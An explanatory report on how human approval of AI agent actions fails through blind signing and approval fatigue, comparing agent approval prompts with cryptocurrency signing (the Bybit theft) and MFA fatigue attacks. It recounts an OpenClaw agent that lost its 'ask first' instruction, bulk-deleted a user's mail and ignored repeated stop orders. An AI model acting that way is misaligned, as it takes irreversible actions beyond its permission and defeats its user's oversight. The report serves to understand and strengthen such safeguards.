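# Blind signing and approval fatigue in human approval of AI agent actions

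## What is a person asked to do when an AI agent requests approval?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms and sending email. Many agents pause before an action with consequences and ask a person to allow or refuse it. Developers treat this approval step as a safeguard because a person sees the action before it happens, even if the agent has misunderstood its task or a malicious web page has misled it.

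Human approval can fail in two well-known ways. Blind signing means approving a request whose real content the approver cannot read or check. Approval fatigue means scrutinizing requests less because they come too often. Both leave the same record as careful consent, which is a click on "yes".

### One request, from proposal to execution

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the third-quarter budget to Priya in accounting. The agent's language model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool (here, the one for sending email) and gives the exact details, such as the recipient's address and the location of the file to attach. The model cannot send the email itself, so an ordinary program receives the text and acts on it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Software between the agent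 and the service can apply permission rules before it forwards a call, as Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A person can still stop the email at that point.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents the sequence for developers who build on its agent software. The program first checks the call against rules that a user or administrator has set in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. If no rule decides the call, the program sends the tool's name and input to the user's application and pauses, indefinitely if necessary. The application turns those details into an approval prompt, which can let the user allow the call, allow it with changes (such as a corrected address), allow it and save a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt next time, or refuse it and tell the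 agent why. If the user approves, the tool runs and the agent continues its task.

The user sees only the prompt and relies on the application's developer to ensure that it matches both the agent's proposal and what the mail server does. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require a particular interface, so each developer decides what the prompt contains.

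### What current agents show

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt for a command shows a short description written by the agent ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a line saying that the command requires approval. Anthropic lists up to four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is designed to ask less often. It runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can access, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that controls when Codex must stop and ask.

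Browser agents rely more on plans. In Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". The agent is then meant to ask again before it sends communications, submits forms, modifies data or schedules events, and it may hand the browser back to the user for the last step of a payment. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and its approach. Once the user approves, the agent works alone within those limits, though it still asks before steps such as downloading a file. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asks less of the user. Its side panel starts in a mode in which, according to Anthropic, Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval.

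The person with the budget would see quite different things under these designs. A command prompt could show the full address and file path. A plan might show only that the agent will email the budget to Priya, before the agent has looked up which Priya and which file.

The broadest survey of such designs comes from Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They catalogued 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Sixteen let people limit which files, networks or tools the agent can reach, and 14 let people write rules for it. Most approval prompts concern a single command or call. The commonest set of answers is yes or no plus an option to remember the choice; a few products also let the reviewer edit the action or attach comments. The information on the screen varies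 more:

| What the prompt shows | Examples in the survey by Wang and colleagues | What a reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare request to allow an action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | Almost nothing |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code | The exact action, for someone who can read it |
| The command with an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions | The action and the reason for concern |
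| A comparison of old and new file contents | Claude Code file edits, Devin | Every changed line |
| A plan | Devin | The approach, without the individual steps |
| A summary with expandable detail | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | As much as the reviewer opens |

Wang and colleagues observe that the rarer kinds of approval come with the most detailed displays, while the everyday prompt for a single command gives the reviewer the least information. Their figures call for some caution because they worked from public documentation, one researcher classified most of the material with spot-checks from a second, and a count of products that offer a prompt does not measure how often users see one.

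Users now see fewer approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode, released by OpenAI in April 2026, in which a separate agent handles approval requests at the sandbox boundary that used to go to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a similar change for August, and in October the company said that most Claude apps would follow. Wang and colleagues' statement that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe no longer fits these products. People still approve plans, actions that a standing rule marks "ask", and, in Claude Code, requests that come up after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

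### Five conditions for a real control

A click on "Allow" gives a person control over the agent only if all of the following hold:

1. The prompt shows the true action.
2. The reviewer can understand the consequences of that action.
3. The reviewer pays attention.
4. Refusing is practicable.
5. The approved action is the one that runs.

A person approving an action has to judge whether the prompt describes it accurately. A prompt that reads "Send the budget to Priya" may match what the user wanted, but it would read the same if the agent had picked a Priya at another company or attached the wrong spreadsheet. A description written by the agent is weak evidence, because the agent's understanding of the task is part of what the person is checking. Descriptions that come with a tool are not much more reliable. Yan points out that no central authority verifies whether the names and descriptions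 of Model Context Protocol tools fully describe their effects. As a safeguard for saved permissions, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow.

An accurate prompt can still be useless to the person reading it. A request to send a spreadsheet may show the correct address and file path, but the reviewer may not know that the spreadsheet contains a hidden page of salaries. According to Wang and colleagues, technical users can judge an action from raw command text, but other people typically cannot. Yan, who studies people without a software background, attributes their difficulty to having to judge spending, publishing, deletion and access to private data from technical tool names that do not express any of these.

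Blind signing means approving an action without knowing what it is. The description may be empty or false, or it may be accurate but written in a language the approver cannot read.

Approval fatigue is a failure of attention, and it can occur even when the prompt is clear. One request to a coding agent, such as reworking an application's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts, and the developer has to interrupt other work to answer each one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts. The 97% does not by itself prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands. People may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they are worried about safety.

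Whether a reviewer can realistically refuse depends on what happens afterward. In Claude Code, a refusal with a comment sends the reason to the agent, which continues working. A refusal without a comment, in the main conversation, stops the agent's turn. Someone who needs the budget to reach Priya before a meeting loses minutes to that stop, and a reviewer who can refuse only by abandoning the task has a strong reason to approve actions that look slightly off. The remaining condition, that the approved action is the one that runs, requires binding, which is a technical guarantee that nothing swaps the recipient or the file after the click.

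A reviewer's judgement can still be wrong when all five conditions are met. Its quality can be measured by the catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses, and the wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but prevents the agent from doing any work.

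An approval rate like Anthropic's 97% isn't enough to calculate either the catch rate (the share of harmful actions refused) or the wrongful refusal rate (the share of harmless actions refused). For example, a reviewer might approve 970 of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of which are harmful. If the 30 refusals include all 10 harmful actions, the catch rate is 100% and the wrongful refusal rate is about 2% (20 of 990). If all 30 refusals are of harmless actions, the catch rate is zero and the wrongful refusal rate is about 3%. To measure these rates, an experimenter has to know which actions were harmful, usually by planting them. When Anthropic did this with paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of the harmful actions.

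### An enforced gate and an instruction to ask first

A person can't review an action if the approval prompt never appears. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, described what happened when she let OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home, work on her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and, in the words Willison (2026) quotes, "don't action until I tell you to." Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

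Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses a long session's history to make room. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting mail in bulk. The screenshot that Willison reproduces shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then ordering the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, stopped it by killing the running processes.

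This is one person's account of one failure, but it shows that Yue's "ask first" rule existed only as text for the model to read, so losing the text removed the rule. Weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox could not have revealed this, because an agent that obeys such an instruction looks the same from outside as one that cannot act without permission. The account provides no evidence about how well people review approval prompts, because Yue never got one.

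An enforced gate is part of the program that executes tool calls. The program holds an email, for example, until a person answers, regardless of what the model remembers. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Wang and colleagues examined 14 production policy layers and found that five depend on the model's own compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave."

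One product can contain both kinds of safeguard. Google's browser agent checks a fixed list before it visits certain sensitive sites, so requests for confirmation there do not depend on the model's judgement. But before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", as 9to5Google reported. Claude Code's automated reviewer falls between the two. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the reviewer blocks matching actions, but it finds that boundary by re-reading the conversation at every check. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message, as it removed Yue's, and advises users who want a hard guarantee to add a rule that denies the action.

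Claude Code matches deny rules for shell commands against the text of the command, so a rule that blocks a program may miss it when the agent starts it with a differently written command. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for limits that do not depend on the text.

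## Why do cryptocurrency users sign transactions they cannot read?

Cryptocurrency wallets enforce approval more strictly than most AI agents do. A wallet is a program or small device that holds a private key, the secret number that proves control of an account. Funds leave the account only with a digital signature made with that key, and the wallet normally signs only after its owner presses "confirm". The signature covers the exact data of the request, so changing a single character afterwards makes it invalid. Even with these protections, people lose large sums through requests they approved themselves.

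### What a signature authorizes

Most of the research concerns Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) that also runs programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money and move it according to its code. To swap one currency for another on a trading website, for example, a user signs a call to a contract. The call specifies one of the contract's functions and its inputs, such as the amount and the recipient. Other calls let a third party spend the user's money up to a set limit, or change who controls an account.

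Qin and Duan (2026) describe the usual sequence in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*. A website assembles the request, the wallet displays it, and the user signs or rejects it. Some signed requests go straight to the blockchain as transactions. Others, such as logins and permissions to spend money later, stay off the blockchain at first, so the signer has trouble tracing what they eventually do.

Signing a single misread request can empty an account, and no bank or administrator can reverse the transaction once the network has recorded it. The issuers of some currencies can freeze an account, and exchanges can block stolen money that passes through them, but the signer cannot cancel the transaction.

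### Raw data, plain messages and structured data

A wallet receives a contract call in machine-readable form. A short code replaces the function's name (0x42712a67 for one common way of swapping currencies), and the inputs follow as long hexadecimal numbers. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, reproduces one such request, which is about 300 characters long and mostly zeros, with an unbroken row of f's in the middle. Because f is the highest hexadecimal digit, that row is the largest number the format can hold, and in a permission to spend it means "no limit". Some wallets show only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request, and nobody can recover the contents from it.

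Wallets can't simply translate the call into plain language, because its effect also depends on the contract it runs on. Trail of Bits points out that the same transfer function can have a different result on a contract that deducts a fee. A readable function name may not explain much either. In the discussion under *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal on the Ethereum Research forum, one participant observed that a function called "swap" with two inputs doesn't show which currency the user gives up and which they receive.

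Hardware wallets, small devices that keep the key away from the computer, have the same problem and a much smaller screen. Trail of Bits says they can decode only the simplest transactions. Ledger, a manufacturer, lets services write apps that display their own transactions properly, but fewer than 200 existed in June 2025, and many were for simple wallets. A newer standard, Clear Signing, is a simpler way to give wallets the missing instructions.

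Plain messages, which websites often use for logins, are easier to read because the wallet shows an ordinary sentence. But a sentence such as "verify your account to continue" can appear in an honest or a fraudulent request, and the signer can't tell from it what someone will do with the signature.

Structured data was supposed to be both precise and readable. Under EIP-712 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 712), a website sends the data with a description of its fields, so the wallet can list "to", "amount" and "deadline" on separate lines. In an example from Trail of Bits, a user swaps about 800 dollars' worth of one dollar-linked currency for another. One amount appears as 800000000 and the other as 800000000000000000000, because the two currencies count in different units. The deadline, 8:30 a.m. on 8 May 2024, appears as 1715157000. The currencies appear only as 40-character addresses.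 Every field has a label, but the signer still has to convert the amounts and look up the addresses.

Real requests can be far longer. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* shows a photograph of a hardware wallet displaying the 54th field of a single request for its owner to verify, with more to come. A signer who presses "next" through all of them is effectively signing blind. Fields can also contain other requests. For example, a field labelled "data" may hold an entire contract call in hexadecimal, which EIP-712 provides no way to decode.

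### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, three executives of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a cold wallet. Exchanges use cold wallets to keep reserves offline. According to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, the chief financial officer called the chief executive, Ben Zhou, half an hour later and said all of the ether was gone. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion.

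Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, provided by Safe, that released funds only after three authorized people had signed. Zhou signed last. *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK, summarizes the account he gave on a livestream about two hours after the theft. He said the signers were on Safe's genuine website, which showed the correct address and transaction data, and that he then approved the request on his Ledger device without checking the data on its screen.

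The page was false. Bybit (2025) reported that attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to get into Safe's systems, and that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a compromise at Bybit. The exchange had an obvious interest in that finding, though it said Safe had acknowledged the compromise on its own side. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the altered website worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from this wallet. It then displayed the intended transfer but sent the signers' devices a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

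It is less certain what the devices displayed. Rivas and colleagues at the security company NCC Group reconstructed it by loading the genuine and false requests into MetaMask, a popular browser wallet, and showed how such a request looks on a hardware wallet that supports EIP-712. The two requests had the same fields, filled with similar-looking hexadecimal. The most important difference was the code for the type of operation, which was 0 in the genuine request and 1 in the false one. Trail of Bits judged that most users would have found such details nearly impossible to detect. Even a signer who knew the code might have approved the request, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same code that January. CertiK notes that the false request also contained a function named "transfer", which looked less suspicious than a request to upgrade the wallet would have.

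Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest or careless person, but it gave little protection here because all three signers relied on the same website, and a single false page could deceive them all. The hardware wallets kept the keys secret, but the attackers didn't need the keys once the owners had signed the transaction. Bybit also had software that checked withdrawals for suspicious patterns. In the Communications of the ACM article *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an outside security researcher said such systems can miss this kind of attack because a transaction that authorized people were tricked into signing may look normal.

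Security specialists disagree about how much blame the signers deserve. CertiK says that the signer neglected to verify the details on the device. Rivas and colleagues think a review of the data could have prevented the theft, but they also say that its format made a mistake easy and that companies should expect blind signing to happen. According to Trail of Bits, a proper check involves comparing the request with the intended action on the main computer, matching its hash against the one on the device, and decoding it again on a second computer. This takes several minutes per transaction, which is unrealistic for someone making everyday payments but reasonable for an exchange moving hundreds of millions of dollars. Zhou told the New York Times, "I should have paid more attention on this area." But a glance at the Ledger screen would not have been enough, because someone had to decode the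 request independently.

Rivas and colleagues also criticize the choice of wallet. Safe's contract could carry out almost any operation, so its requests had to use general-purpose fields. Requests to a contract that could only transfer money would have needed little more than an amount and a recipient, which a person can read.

CertiK describes a theft before Bybit's, in October 2024, in which Radiant Capital lost about $50 million after its signers also saw a legitimate transaction on screen while their hardware wallets received a malicious one. Recovering stolen money is slow. Communications of the ACM quoted an estimate that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million of Bybit's loss, under 3% of the total. In August 2026, Bybit announced a lawsuit against North Korea and a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets (Bybit, 2026).

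### A false screen and an unreadable one

Bybit's signers had two displays. The web page showed a readable but false version of the transaction, while the hardware wallet showed the true request in a form that people could hardly read. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* describes the second failure this way: "The wallet displayed the data correctly — it was the humans who couldn't read it."

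Reading more carefully doesn't help a signer detect a false screen. Everything on the web page matched the plan, so studying it for an hour would only have made the signer more confident. The signer needs a trusted display, whose content an attacker cannot alter. An unreadable request needs to be translated by a source the attacker doesn't control, or the translation may be false too.

Claude Code's approval prompt has a similar pairing, with the agent's readable description alongside the exact command.

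### How ordinary users decide

Qin and Duan asked how people judge wallet requests when nobody has tampered with the screen. They first surveyed 50 users, three-quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. In the survey, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at the network or the expiry date. Users had the most trouble with function names, which some called "developer-only". Most (64%) said they mainly trusted familiar wallet interfaces or well-known brands, while 32% said they relied on contract data they could verify.

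These habits suit an ordinary bank payment, where the amount and the payee are most of what matters, but they are less useful for a contract call. A permission to spend, for example, may move no money today and still expose the whole balance later. Trust in a familiar interface failed at Bybit because the attackers had changed that interface.

In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people eight simulated MetaMask requests and asked whether they would sign. Seventy percent would sign a vote in an online organization, and 60% would sign a request to create an NFT (a unique digital token). Only 23.3% would sign a transfer between blockchains. Between 40% and 46.7% would sign each of the other five requests, although their dangers were very different: a marketplace login (46.7%), a regular spending request (43.3%), a request from a suspicious contract (43.3%), an unlimited spending permission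 (40%) and a phishing request that imitated a legitimate one (40%).

These participants refused the phishing request 60% of the time, but they also refused the regular spending request 57% of the time, so most of their apparent caution had little to do with which request was dangerous. On average, they rated the marketplace login as riskier than the phishing request. They rated the unlimited permission the riskiest by far, at 4.33 out of 5, but 40% would still have signed it.

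The study had only 30 participants, so the difference between 43.3% and 40% is one person, and each type of request appeared only once. Participants had no money at stake, and refusing had no consequences. In real use, refusing may mean giving up on the service, and Trail of Bits says people often sign unreadable data because a service offers them no alternative.

### Testing a plain-language decoder

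Qin and Duan then built the Signature Semantic Decoder to make requests readable. It works out who is asking for what and adds a panel beside the usual MetaMask view. The panel gives a one-sentence summary, such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf" (Uniswap is a trading service and USDC a dollar-linked currency). The important details and a green, yellow or red risk label appear below the summary.

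In one experiment, half of 128 experienced wallet users saw an imitation of the ordinary MetaMask screen, and the other half saw the same screen with a decoder added. Each person decided whether to sign each of six requests, which experts had already graded for risk.

| Request | Experts' risk grade | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace login | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
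| NFT creation | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Transfer between blockchains or currency swap | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited spending permission | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan report that the decoder raised overall accuracy from 67.9% to 84.2%. The decoder group signed more of the low-risk requests and fewer of the high-risk ones, so the decoder did more than frighten people out of signing. About 82% of that group caught the phishing request, against 67% of those with the ordinary screen, and wrongful refusals of the login fell from 38.5% to under 14%. The drawback was that many people using the decoder refused a transfer or swap that the experts considered only moderately risky. Some participants complained that the tool labelled a request "medium" without saying why.

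With the additional text, average mental demand fell from 67.8 to 42.6 and frustration from 61.2 to 38.7 on a standard workload questionnaire. It's less clear whether the decoder slowed people down, because Qin and Duan give two sets of times, one with a difference of about seven seconds per request and the other about one second.

The paper has other inconsistencies. The signing percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people, not two groups of 64, and several statistical tests also imply about 103 participants. The overall accuracy figures don't match the individual results either. Averaging the four requests with a clear right answer gives 62.5% for the ordinary screen and about 88% for the decoder. The decoder's benefit is large on either calculation, but its exact size is uncertain.

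It is also unclear what the participants learned. The decoder marked the login as low risk and the unlimited permission as high risk, as the experts had, so a person could score well by following the colours without understanding the request. The participants mentioned the risk labels more often than any other feature. Qin and Duan did not test what happens when the decoder is wrong, but one participant said that "if it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

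The decoder also runs on the user's computer, between the website and the wallet's display. It helps with unreadable requests, but an attacker who controlled that computer could presumably make the decoder's summary as false as the page that Bybit's executives saw.

### When the screen is right and the outcome is still a surprise

A signer can read an accurate request and still not know what will happen, because the result may depend on the contract that carries it out. Panicker, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding End-User Perception of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts*, studied this with 110 users, using the contract behind USDT, a widely used dollar-linked currency. The company that runs USDT can pause all transfers, blacklist a user, replace the contract's code or raise the transfer fee, which was zero at the time. MetaMask doesn't show users any of these possibilities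 when they send USDT.

Panicker and colleagues copied the contract to a test network, changed its settings and took screenshots of MetaMask as transfers arrived in full, arrived minus a fee or failed. They asked participants whether the screens were enough to understand each outcome. For the full transfer, 82.7% said yes, compared with 31.8% for the reduced transfer and 35.5% for the failed one. One participant objected that the screen had stated that 5 USDT would be sent. These figures reflect participants' opinions of the screens rather than tested comprehension, and confident users may well have overestimated how much they understood.

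The study found direct evidence of misplaced confidence when it mixed real risks with invented ones. The invented risks included the recipient rejecting the money, and the sender's whole balance being sent if it was too small to cover the payment. Neither can happen, but between 36% and 40% of participants said they had fully known that they could. Apart from the obvious risk of insufficient funds, no real risk was familiar to more than about 31% of participants.

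Panicker and colleagues found no significant difference in risk perception between people who rated themselves as programmers and those who didn't, or between people with high and low self-rated experience of blockchain services. The 79% of participants who thought they were good at anticipating what a contract would do were no more aware of the risks than the rest.

Panicker and colleagues found some of the same risks in other currencies. Of 78 other heavily used contracts, 15 allowed someone to pause transfers, but blacklisting, replacing the code and raising a transfer fee were each possible in only one. A user could therefore make many transfers without encountering a contract that behaves unexpectedly. Reading the source code would reveal these powers, but only 19 of the 85 participants with some programming ability had ever read a smart contract's code.

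## Why do people say yes after repeated requests?

A login approval is much easier to understand than a cryptocurrency transaction. With push-based multi-factor authentication (MFA), which many employers use, a worker enters a password and then taps "approve" on a phone notification to finish logging in. The tap is meant to show that whoever has the password also has the phone. The worker only needs to approve their own logins and refuse the rest, but people still approve logins that an attacker started.

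### Approving an attacker's login

In an MFA fatigue attack, someone with a stolen password keeps trying to log in, sending a notification to the account owner's phone each time, until the owner approves one. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, gives several reasons why this works. The user may press the wrong button, give in to stop the notifications, or assume that one of the requests must be genuine.

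In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's internal systems through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked access until the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker went on to reach several other employees' accounts, gain wider permissions in tools such as Slack and G-Suite, post a message to the whole company, and download some internal messages and invoice data. Uber was still investigating when it published the update, but had found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or payment details.

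Uber did not say how many requests the contractor received or why they finally accepted one. Withholding approval had not ended the attack, because the attacker still had the password and could ask again with almost no effort. To keep the attacker out, the contractor had to withhold approval every time.

Microsoft counted about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). Most such attempts fail. Weinert's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports that users accepted 5% of the 15,000 attacks on businesses that Cisco's researchers examined from June 2023 to May 2024. Cisco's incident responders traced 25% of their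 cases in early 2024 to a user who had accepted a fraudulent request. But companies call in responders mainly after an attack has succeeded, so that figure is a poor measure of how often people give in.

Repetition helps an attacker even if the user never becomes less careful. If each request has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. For twenty requests, it is about 18%. The 4.9% figure is close to Cisco's 5%, but that may be a coincidence, since the two companies measured different users in different ways.

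It is harder to tell whether repeated requests also wear people down. In Cisco's data, most users who accepted a fraudulent request had received between one and five, and only a few had received 20 to 50. But attackers usually sent a few requests and moved on to someone else, so few users received enough requests to show whether persistence works. A proper test would compare the acceptance rate for the first request with the rates for the fifth and the twentieth.

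### Typing a number instead of tapping "approve"

Number matching requires the user to type a number from the login screen into the app on their phone, instead of just tapping to approve. When an attacker is logging in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user can't see it and can't approve the request out of annoyance or habit alone. CISA adds that every request has its own number, so flooding the user with requests doesn't help the attacker either.

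Weinert says number matching and "additional context", which shows the login's location and the app involved, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies with Microsoft's customers. He gives no figures and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Microsoft later made number matching standard for push approvals, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

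An attacker can still send the number to the user by another route and persuade them to type it. A false login page can also pass the user's details to the real site as they enter them. The user then thinks the login is their own and has reason to complete it. Cisco Talos' *State of the art phishing MFA bypass* recommends WebAuthn, a standard in which the user's device proves its identity with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine website, but notes that organizations have been slow to adopt it. CISA (2022) also urges all organizations to use phishing-resistant methods and treats number matching as an interim measure for those that can't.

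*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current US standard, was published in July 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It no longer accepts a method in which the user compares a code on the phone with one on the login screen and then taps "approve", because people can tap without comparing. NIST says fatigue attacks have shown them doing so. The user must now transfer the code from one device to the other. Picking it from a short list isn't enough, because a user who guesses among three numbers will be right a third of the time. NIST also requires at least six digits, whereas Microsoft's 2022 version used two, and recommends limiting how many notifications a service sends after the last successful login. It still does not class the method as phishing-resistant.

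Number matching works because the genuine user can see the number on the login screen and the victim of an attack can't. With an AI agent, the user did start the session, so copying a number from the screen would prove only that they were present, not that they had checked which Priya was about to receive the budget.

### Habits from other dialogs

Habituation means responding less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. A worker may approve the same login notification hundreds of times a year. Because nothing bad follows, the worker gradually stops thinking about the notification before approving it.

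This habit may carry over to unfamiliar requests that look similar. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept blindly the more the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text people click through when installing software. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary lowered the acceptance rate, although earlier work in social psychology had suggested that politeness would raise it. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long users took and whether they opened the help page.

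Researchers concluded from one experiment that licence agreements had trained people to click "accept". The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied how the dialog looked, not how many agreements people had seen before.

Android phones once required users to accept a list of everything an app could access, such as contacts or text messages, before installing it. Users saw these lists often but rarely read them. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and found that 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. They then watched 25 people install an app in a laboratory study. Of the 24 they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

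Three of the ten participants who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant said she had once worried about apps tracking her location, but stopped worrying because so many asked to. About 90% of apps displayed the list, so users could infer almost nothing about whether a particular app was risky from the fact that the list appeared.

Reading the permission screen would not always have helped. In the survey, only eight of 302 people correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

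Laboratory studies of browser warnings found similar inattention. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews several studies of certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. Such a warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set it up badly. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked past a warning without reading it, even though their task was to spot fraudulent websites. Only one could later describe its contents. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues gave 100 people tasks that triggered warnings. On a bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a different warning.

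The laboratory setting may have inflated these rates. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. The experiments also did not compare how people responded to their first and tenth warnings, so they can't show whether people continued because of habituation or because they didn't understand the warning.

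Akhawe and Felt's own data on Chrome users bear more directly on frequency. Users clicked through the commonest certificate error more often, and faster, than the rarer ones:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of certificate warnings | Users who clicked through | Time by which about half of the click-throughs had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name mismatch | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
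| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that regular users of a site with an untrusted issuer expect the warning because they see it on every visit, while a warning about an expired certificate can suddenly appear on a site that worked the day before. If so, people may be responding to surprise as much as to frequency.

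### When harm is rare

A reviewer who sees one harmful action in every hundred can approve everything and be right 99% of the time. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% of searches did.

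Training does not remove the effect. Researchers have found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Real targets can be even rarer than those in Wolfe's experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them at well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

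The targets in these studies stay in view, so a brief lapse of attention doesn't explain why people miss them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older research on vigilance. An approval prompt also waits for an answer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats.

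Demanding stronger evidence is partly rational. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, compares how likely the evidence would be if the case were harmful with how likely it would be if the case were harmless. To keep expected losses as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when

P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of a miss]

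where p is the share of cases that are harmful. If both mistakes cost the same, the right-hand side is 1 when half the cases are harmful and 99 when 1% are. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore become much harder to alarm. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the threshold at 1% goes back to 1. For Bybit's signers, a needless refusal would have been cheap compared with the theft. The formula doesn't excuse looking at less of the evidence, though.

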